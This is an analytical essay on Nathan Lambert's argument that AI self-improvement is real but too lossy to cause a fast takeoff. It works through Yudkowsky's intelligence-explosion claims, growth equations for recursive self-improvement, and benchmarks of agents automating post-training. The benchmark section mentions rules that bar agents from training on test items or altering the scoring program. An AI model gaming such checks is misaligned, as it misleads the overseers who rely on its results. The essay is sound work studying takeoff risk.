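# Nathan Lambert's case that AI self-improvement is real but will not cause a fast takeoff

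## What does Lambert claim, and what is he arguing against?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI improves AI, and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Some people expect such a loop to lead to a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues against this in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on 22 March 2026 in his newsletter Interconnects AI. He thinks AI has begun to improve AI and models are becoming central to building their successors, but friction in that work will stop the gains from compounding and so prevent a fast takeoff. He calls this weaker loop lossy self-improvement (LSI).

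Lambert trains language models for a living and has organised that work himself, so he describes its frictions from experience, but he sees the companies with the strongest models from outside. *Farewell Ai2*, a later Interconnects AI post, recounts his doctorate at Berkeley, his time from May 2022 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and his work from October 2023 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. His MATS profile, *Nathan Lambert*, lists him as Ai2's former lead for post-training, the later stage of building a model. At Ai2 he worked on Olmo, a family of models whose whole recipe is public, though he grants that their performance was far from the frontier. He left some time after the essay appeared. By November, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) was writing about Trillium Labs, his new non-profit for post-training.

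### How labs build a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text using billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It produces a passage by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a chunk of a word, from the tokens so far.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to make this prediction on text from the web, books and code. Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that labs collect 10 to 20 times as much data as they use. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the opening "The president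 of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which Lambert's team at Ai2 made by post-training the same base model, responds with two sentences about Bush and his terms in office.

Post-training accounts for the difference between those two replies. Developers first train the model on example requests with good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned which of two answers people prefer. When a computer can check the answer directly, as with a sum or a program that must pass its tests, that check provides the score. Current recipes use several such rounds in sequence. For GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026,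 Interconnects AI lists fine-tuning on examples and then separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general use. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a cluster of chips.

Labs can't work out from theory which data, architecture or settings to choose, so their researchers run experiments. They try an idea at small scale, measure the result, and decide whether to include it in the large, expensive run. Even modest runs cost a lot. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a mid-sized model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, the processors on which labs train models. Lambert treats the rate and scale of such experiments as the basic units of progress in AI, so much of his argument concerns how AI affects them.

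Scaling laws, the nearest thing the field has to a theory, are measured relationships between resources and results. The best known is that pretraining loss falls predictably as a lab adds computing, data and parameters. Lambert reports a similar pattern for the computing used in reinforcement learning and for inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model. In both cases performance rises log-linearly, as P = a + b·log C, where P is performance and C is computing. Each tenfold increase in C raises P by the same amount, so performance grows linearly when computing grows exponentially. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends on whether one is measuring performance or computing.

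### The idea Lambert opposes

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the explosion would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opened his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage.

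Yudkowsky had by then spent more than a decade on the idea. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) introduced the "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself, and Lambert quotes the definition. The same chapter separates weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is the weak kind, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brain stays the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the system better at improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that a young AI would at first improve only minor components, using clear measures of success set by its programmers, who would do most of the improving. Lambert describes the research agents of 2026 in similar terms.

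Yudkowsky had dropped most of this caution by December 2008, when he wrote "Recursive Self-Improvement" during a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post. Lambert picks out a line that describes recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Suppose an AI uses an algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and someone asks it to write a better one. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI can install the result in itself and use the improved memory on the next task.

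Yudkowsky uses a bond to explain the difference this makes. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows linearly, y = m·t. If the investor reinvests the interest in more bonds, dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t). He used these equations to show why past trends are a poor guide once the output of a process becomes its input, but he did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI.

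Yudkowsky predicted something more extreme than exponential growth. He argued that when a chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it should either "flatline or blow up". An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up, perhaps by half, but only once. A nuclear pile dies down if each neutron releases an average of 0.9994 further neutrons, and runs away at 1.0006. A self-improving AI would rise at a pace comfortable for people only if diminishing returns took exactly the right form. Yudkowsky called this possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought history had nearly ruled it out. He expected an AI to go "FOOM", leaving everything else far behind in weeks or hours.

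Lambert predicts that models will help improve models, and that progress will neither die away nor explode. According to the keyhole argument, a system that runs only on its own output would need a finely tuned law to stay on that middle course. Lambert's forecast doesn't need one, because in his picture people still choose the experiments and outside money still buys the chips. It does require the loop to stay partly open in this way, and much of the disagreement is about how long it will.

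Versions of Lambert's objections go back to that debate and its aftermath. In February 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people got many details right, and which no single insight can suddenly improve. Earlier, in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the debate, a reader named Goetz argued that ever more research in one field brings only logarithmic returns. He also argued that the flatline-or-explode claim is convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts growth. Yudkowsky answered that bureaucracy and bad incentives do slow human economies, but that an AI would not have them because they come from human stupidity and conflicting interests. He asked why the AI wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism". Lambert's reply, in effect, is that AI development happens inside companies, which have that bureaucracy.

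### Three assumptions and three frictions

In the Interconnects AI essay, Lambert breaks recursive self-improvement (RSI) into three assumptions. The first is that the loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing further models. The second is that the loop amplifies itself, with the next models bringing bigger improvements than the current ones did. The third is that the loop keeps running without losing efficiency, so no added friction flattens the exponential early.

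The last assumption is stronger than an explosion requires. A loop can waste some effort in every round and still speed up, as long as each round gains more than it wastes. For Lambert's conclusion to hold, then, the friction has to be large or has to grow as the models improve. He says it does grow, writing that the more computing and agents a lab puts on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up".

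The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that definition, Lambert says RSI is already happening, but he denies that it compounds.

Lambert argues that, in hindsight, progress will look "more linear than exponential". He doesn't say which measure of progress he means, so the prediction is hard to test. He draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that each further step towards understanding intelligence is harder than the last. Lambert had used the same passage from Allen in April 2025 to argue against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. The passage offers thin evidence. It notes that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. But patents are a rough measure of invention, and the figure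 describes a world in which only people invent, which believers in RSI expect to change.

The three frictions are closer to Lambert's own trade, and they carry more of the argument.

- **Narrow automation.** Agents are good at pushing a single number up or down, whereas building a leading model means making many ideas and many measures work together.
- **Diminishing returns to parallel agents.** Copies of similar models tend to propose similar things, and a few researchers' intuition and the time that experiments take end up setting the pace.
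- **Resources and politics.** However good the models become, people will decide who gets chips worth billions of dollars, though Lambert rates this as a small drag by itself.

Lambert says that friction breaks all three assumptions. He does not say which kind of friction breaks which assumption, but a rough pairing is possible. If skill at narrow tasks does not carry over to building models, amplification weakens. Crowding among agents reduces efficiency, and human control of budgets keeps the loop from closing.

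### How much he concedes

Lambert still expects AI to bring "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and at least a year of rapid progress at the cutting edge. He thinks two or perhaps three labs are consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the means to build the next ones. He allows that the coming systems could pass the popular test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is whether a system could be a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. That test is hard to judge because models beat people at some things and fail at others, so they may never look like a substitute colleague even where using one is far more effective than working with a person. In the Interconnects AI comments under the essay, he went further and told a reader, "I think we already have AGI."

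He also concedes that a good part of AI research itself will be automated. This is already happening in engineering, where people get much more done and models help run large clusters of chips with less idle time. Basic model research comes next. Models will move from writing low-level code for the chips to choosing architectures and settings and running minor experiments of their own.

Lambert argues that engineering gains aren't enough to sustain the acceleration because they are "fixed improvements" in how fast and how widely a lab can experiment. If better software lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the lab keeps that doubling but doesn't automatically get another. For the acceleration to continue, a third era would have to follow the first two, and he sees no simple way to reach it by scaling up one quantity. It would require either using thousands of agents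 at once or models that make more original discoveries, on the order of the next paradigm after inference-time scaling, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers. He suggests that the missing pieces may include continual learning, where a model goes on learning after its release, and world models, which simulate how an environment behaves. He writes that AI will make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", meaning steady improvement on a known measure, but he worries that this won't lead to a new paradigm.

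This is the most important step in the essay and the one with the weakest support. Lambert gives reasons why paradigm shifts are hard and acknowledges that his view of them is a worry. But he gives no argument that enough cheap, competent experiments could not produce one.

The essay's warning that the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential is mathematically sound. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Its standard form is y = K/(1 + e^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling. While y is small, this is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(kt). The exponential is only about 1% higher than the sigmoid when the sigmoid is at 1% of its ceiling, about 11% higher at 10%, and twice as high at the halfway mark. Someone near the bottom therefore cannot tell from the curve alone which one they are on.

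A steep early curve doesn't reveal a ceiling either. Sigmoids can also stack, and if each new one begins before the last one flattens, their sum can look exponential for a long time. Lambert himself lists three: the scaling-up of models that produced GPT-4 in 2023, inference-time scaling and reasoning models by 2025, and the polishing of the whole AI workflow in 2026. So the sigmoid remark gives no independent reason to expect a slowdown. It depends on the claim about the third era, that nobody has the next curve yet and that AI will not readily supply it.

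### The word "lossy"

Readers objected to the name almost at once. One reader in the Interconnects AI thread called "lossy" a misnomer, having expected an argument that self-improvement raises one ability while degrading others. The reader instead found an argument about structural bottlenecks, and took its message to be "RSI can't happen" rather than an account of how a lossy loop behaves. A second reader disliked the word because it already has a meaning in information theory, where lossy compression permanently discards part of the data. That reader thought the term would better suit models that deteriorate after training on poor AI-generated text.

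Lambert replied that he had spent a while looking for a better word, and that the idea "needs a term else it won't catch on as a story people tell". The first reader accepted this explanation.

The objection is mostly right. Lambert hints at the missing argument once, when he says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at tasks outside the training set. In that case improving one ability can weaken another, but he doesn't develop the point. Elsewhere his "loss" is more like that of a lossy cable in electrical engineering, which turns some of the power put into it into heat. The name fits that meaning well enough, but it raises a question that another reader asked him directly, whether the friction is structural or will diminish as models get better at dividing up research among themselves.

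## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Lambert and his opponents agree that AI research gets harder as it goes on, which Lambert calls the complexity brake. They disagree about whether AI can add research labour fast enough to overcome this. Economists have an equation for comparing the growing difficulty with the extra labour.

### The complexity brake

The phrase dates from October 2011, when Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* against the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) presented both positions. Kurzweil used his "Law of Accelerating Returns" to predict that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, with "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". Allen and Greaves replied that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation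 they find.

*The Singularity Isn't Near* disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 and was mostly about brains. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines it, the essay gave three routes by which human-level software could arrive: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Language models are closest to the third route. Labs train them while understanding rather little of what goes on inside, so the difficulty of neuroscience is weak evidence about how hard the next model will be to build.

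Lambert's argument requires the brake to apply to the training recipe instead. He made that case in *State of play of AI progress*, his Interconnects reply to *AI 2027*. GPT-4 answered every query with one set of weights, but ChatGPT later also needed search, code execution and memory. He expected each change to matter less as these layers accumulate. This is a better argument than Allen's patent figures, which Lambert admitted "may be a bit of an extreme case".

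Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen had played on the title of his 2005 book, cited only an essay from 2001, and ignored the book's arguments. The complaint may have been fair, but it doesn't help judge how strong the brake is.

### The growth equation

For that, most people start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. If A doubles, a lab can train an equally good model with half the computing. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

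dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them get in each other's way or try the same things.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed staff adds the same percentage to A each year. If β = 1, the staff adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. Any β above zero makes a fixed staff's percentage gains shrink as A grows, and this effect is the complexity brake.

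Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed staff, this rate falls as A rises, so steady growth needs a growing staff. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing research effort with results instead of counting patents. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom's team's findings that steady progress has required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

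This is good evidence that the brake exists, but much weaker evidence that it is strong enough to make AI self-improvement fade. A better AI model can help develop the next one, which a higher-yielding wheat can't do.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all of it. The amount of research labour is then the computing available for research, C, times the efficiency of the models, so L = C·A. A lab that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many equally good researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

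dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). Higher efficiency now has two effects. It enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate through λ, and it uses up the easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate through β. With computing fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles the workforce for the next round of research, and the loop speeds up.

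Papers define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. The two versions pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. An r of zero means that efficiency grows linearly under Ord's definition, but that extra researchers achieve nothing under the other.

The table shows how much depends on β. It follows training efficiency up to a 1,000-fold gain, with computing held fixed and λ = 0.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and the table uses this as the starting pace.

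| β | r = λ/β | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain | Time to reach it | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | twice the starting rate | 2.7 years | faster than exponential |
| 0.6 | 1 | unchanged | 3.7 years | exponential |
| 1 | 0.6 | about 6% of the starting rate | 20 years | between linear and exponential |
| 1.6 | 0.375 | 0.1% of the starting rate | 540 years | straight line |

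Linear growth would be very slow. With β = 1.6, efficiency would take more than five centuries to rise 1,000-fold, though it rose 700-fold in the seven years after 2019, when staff and computing were both growing. If Lambert's "more linear than exponential" described efficiency with computing held fixed, he would be predicting near-stagnation, which he plainly doesn't believe.

The model behind the table also gives gradual progress across a whole range of values, without requiring one precise value, whereas Yudkowsky claims that a chain of improvements feeding back into itself should flatline or blow up. The growth *rate* does have to rise or fall unless r is exactly 1, but efficiency can keep growing while its growth rate falls. With β = 1, for example, efficiency grows without limit as time to the power 2.5.

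None of this fully establishes Lambert's conclusion, because r determines whether the acceleration lasts, not how large the first jump is. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer has enough computing for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If research labour rose 1,000-fold overnight, progress would be 63 times faster with λ = 0.6. In the row with β = 1, where r is only 0.6, growth would fade from 63 times today's pace to about 4 times, but the 1,000-fold gain would take about four months instead of 20 years.

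That calculation greatly overstates what the machines could achieve, because it assumes that λ stays at 0.6 for a workforce of millions and that experiments need no extra computing. Still, a loop that eventually fades can first produce years of progress in months. Lambert's case therefore also depends on his other frictions, especially the one about parallel agents, to limit the initial jump.

### How good are the estimates of r?

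The most useful estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. They used historical data on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all values at which self-improvement speeds up. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which self-improvement fades.

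Chan and colleagues average the central estimates over the three fields and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

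The estimate of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers working at the same time would make 2.6 times as much progress, although duplicated effort should keep the gain below double. In the standard model, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1. A likely explanation is that labs added chips and researchers over the same period, so the estimate attributes to researchers some gains that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about r. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in small runs, so some past software progress might not have happened without the extra chips. In that case, r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

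A smaller λ would delay the speed-up even if r were right. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, β is about 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then arrives after about three years instead of one and a half. Efficiency would have to rise almost a million-fold to reach it, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation.

There may not be room for a million-fold gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after AI has taken over the research, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches its limits. That range is very wide, and at its low end, a million-fold gain, the loop would reach its tenfold speed-up just as efficiency stopped improving.

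Correcting other errors would raise r. Most estimates leave out post-training and the tools that labs build around a model. They also assume that a more capable researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, gains in ability matter more than these estimates assume.

Other problems could push the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. The estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently it can run them.

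Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize", and want labs and researchers to run experiments instead of analysing the historical record further. The best available estimates lean towards acceleration rather than the brake, but they are much too imprecise to establish it.

### Putting a number on the loss

The substitution L = C·A also relies on the assumption that every gain in efficiency is an equal gain in research labour, and Lambert's argument is largely an attack on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general model in which each link of the loop has its own strength, and they judge that today's feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product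 of these elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency adds only ε% to useful research labour. Self-improvement then accelerates only if ε·r > 1, instead of r > 1. With r at 1.39, the loop fades once ε drops below 0.72, which means losing more than 28% of each proportional gain. At the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range, where r is 1.2, a loss of about 17% is enough. With r at 1.9, it takes a loss of about 47%.

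This gives "lossy" a usable meaning. Lambert never gives such a figure, but he worries that models will improve at some tasks without improving at building models, which amounts to saying that ε is small. He also says that loss and repetition grow with the number of agents, which in these terms means that λ falls as the workforce grows. If r is near 1.2, neither effect has to be extreme to make self-improvement fade instead of speeding up.

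Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the loss in from the start. His threshold is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is how fast research gets harder. If the formula's value is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

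Human reviewers and scarce computing for experiments can both lower χ, and Burtsev allows that χ may change as a lab scales up. These points are consistent with Lambert's case, but having people in the loop doesn't automatically make χ small. χ can be high in a lab with many people involved if they check and adopt AI-written improvements efficiently, and it is low in a fully autonomous system that produces unusable work. Lambert is right that people will keep choosing the experiments and approving the budgets for some time, but that doesn't mean the loop can't compound.

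Labs also learn from each other. In Burtsev's model, a group of labs can pass the threshold together even when each is below it alone, because an improvement at one lab raises productivity at the others and some of the benefit returns to the first lab. A measurement inside a single company could therefore miss that the group has passed the threshold.

In his basic version, however, more money and chips can speed up progress without changing R. So fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is amplifying itself, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look ordinary for a while. Rising difficulty can later push R back below 1, until a new architecture creates more room for improvement. Lambert's stacked sigmoids fit that pattern well, but so does a burst of growth that is over in a year and leaves AI far beyond human ability.

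### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity in a finite time. In the first row of the table, where β is 0.5, this takes about 5.4 years. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. The equation must stop applying some time before then. He wanted to know what produces the asymptote, and whether very fast growth has to have one.

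Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If dA/dt = A·log A, efficiency grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. This eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite on any given date. Such an equation could arise if A stands for the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord found that Kurzweil had suggested the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids a mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil thought unlikely.

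In a smooth equation, this middle ground between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow. It gets much wider once the model includes improvement in rounds, since a lab has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. If it never drops below three months, at most four rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements are.

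The only way to get one is to make the rounds shorter and shorter. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

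Ord proves that an asymptote requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. Rounds that last 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on shrink too slowly. Their total length grows without limit, so there is never a date by which infinitely many have happened. Even small, shrinking improvements are enough if both conditions hold.

In practice, rounds of self-improvement take very different amounts of time. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its tools and prompts, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects each kind of round to reach a minimum duration. He also expects the quickest kinds to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, because redesigning the scaffold around a fixed model can only help so much. Chan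 and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, though labs might avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training.

The delay also caps how fast capability can grow. In Burtsev's model, once research is very fast, a small extra gain in capability multiplies by at most R per development cycle. If R is 1.4 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain doubles at most about once a year, no matter how many researchers the lab adds.

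Ord thinks the most likely course starts with exponential growth at a human pace. Growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much steeper exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. This is a sigmoid, as Lambert predicts, with a possible fast takeoff in the middle. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up, a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous even without further acceleration. Ruling out an asymptote counts against the most extreme predictions, but a fast takeoff doesn't require one, only rapid progress over months.

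### Linear on which scale?

*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists Lambert among those who reserve "RSI" for feedback strong enough to cause growth faster than exponential. Lambert rejects the prospect of such growth and predicts something closer to a straight line. His forecast does not address plain exponential growth, which falls between the two and is roughly what the last several years have brought, measured in computing power.

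Progress over the same years looks linear on another scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Both descriptions are correct, and there may be no fact about which is the natural one.

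General AI progress has the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. A model gains about the same number of points each time its *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, rises tenfold. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would appear as a straight line on the ECI, even though effective compute would have risen ten-billion-fold.

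Lambert's straight line makes more sense on a scale like the ECI than on the effective-compute scale, especially as his own scaling laws relate performance to the logarithm of compute. If the line were in effective compute, the growth rate would collapse almost at once. A quantity that rises from 1 to 10 in its first year and then adds 9 a year grows by 90% in the second year and by 11% in the tenth. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with the social upheaval he predicts in the Interconnects AI essay.

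The growth model can produce that line. Suppose r is below 1, so the loop would fade if computing stayed fixed, but investors keep paying for more chips, so computing grows at a steady rate g. Research labour, C·A, then grows at g plus the growth rate of efficiency. In the long run efficiency grows r times as fast as labour, so its growth rate is g·r/(1−r). With r = 0.6, efficiency grows 1.5 times as fast as computing, so each time computing doubles, efficiency rises 2.8-fold. Effective compute grows exponentially and the ECI rises in a straight line. If r were above 1, and nothing else held the loop back, the line would bend upwards.

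The best version of Lambert's forecast is probably that AI contributes a great deal and the feedback is real, but progress still depends on outside money. This is less calming than the word "linear" suggests, because it means the present exponential growth continues. Progress would slow if computing stopped growing, so his prediction about the shape of the curve is partly a prediction about investment.

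Whether the line bends also depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord shows that taking a logarithm can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it has a vertical asymptote. Switching to a measure with a ceiling can remove even the asymptote. For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks one year, 99% the next and 99.9% the year after, its success rate levels off just below 100%, while the average number of tasks it completes between failures grows tenfold each year.

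## Is the research that AI can automate too narrow?

A more efficient model adds useful research labour only if it can do the research that needs doing. The first friction Lambert describes in his Interconnects AI essay is that agents can do only a narrow part of that research. They can improve one metric, such as test loss, but he considers balancing many metrics at once a very different skill.

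Lambert's clearest example is pretraining, where a model with a lower loss isn't always one that people find more productive, and nobody knows how much the next drop in loss will help. Post-training scores are closer to real tasks, but he doubts that raising them makes models better at designing experiments. He thinks models have already levelled off at writing, because readers want conflicting things. Research leaves far more room for improvement, but he expects models to level off there too, because there are too many things to try and the goal is too broad.

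Lambert claims that the last 1 to 3% of performance is over 90% of the challenge in post-training. If so, an agent that did everything else instantly would shorten the job by less than a tenth. He gives no measurement to support the 90% figure.

### From AutoML to autoresearch

During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, Lambert saw great excitement about a similar idea called AutoML, a field that tried to make software choose a model's architecture and settings. One technique, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. AutoML never changed his job. He expects language models to do more, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

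Coding agents can do more than AutoML, which searched through options that a person had laid out. An agent can read papers, rewrite the training program and fix whatever breaks. But in both cases, somebody still has to decide what counts as a better result.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, shows how much an agent can do once somebody has decided what to measure. The system has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and it stays fixed. The second contains a small language model and its training program, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-English instructions that the user edits. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how many bits it takes the model, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. This is pretraining loss in a form that doesn't depend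 on how a model splits text into tokens. The agent keeps the change if the number falls and discards it otherwise. It can run up to twelve of these experiments an hour.

The method also works well outside AI. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, a program for building web pages that he first wrote in 2005. Willison reports that the search found dozens of small optimisations, which together made Liquid 53% faster with 61% fewer memory allocations. The measure here is nearly the whole goal, since software that produces the same pages in less time is better.

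For a language model, the measure is only a proxy for the goal. The five-minute limit makes it a worse proxy, because it favors changes that help small, short runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If that is right, some of the most valuable improvements look minor in small experiments, and an agent that relies on those experiments would discard them.

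### What PostTrainBench measures

The closest thing to a direct test of Lambert's claim is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for post-training. *PostTrainBench* gave each agent a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The agent got no starter code, training data or settings. The rules forbade it to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or hand in a different model. The benchmark paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks.

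In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at writing Python functions. The agent tested the model before training, and it scored zero. The agent then searched the web for a dataset and wrote a filter to remove test questions from it. Its first training run hit a time limit when it was 38% done. The agent then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, found a missing file that was breaking the evaluation, and trained once more on 30,000 examples. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the model scored 37.3%, and the agent's own usage had cost $4.62.

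Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score when the paper came out in March 2026. The table compares its results with those of the untrained base models and of the official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained for general use. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four models.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
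|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Medical dialogue | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| **Weighted average** | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

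The weights are larger for tests on which official post-training raises scores less, so all seven tests count equally in measuring how much of the gap between the base model and the official version an agent closes. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap.

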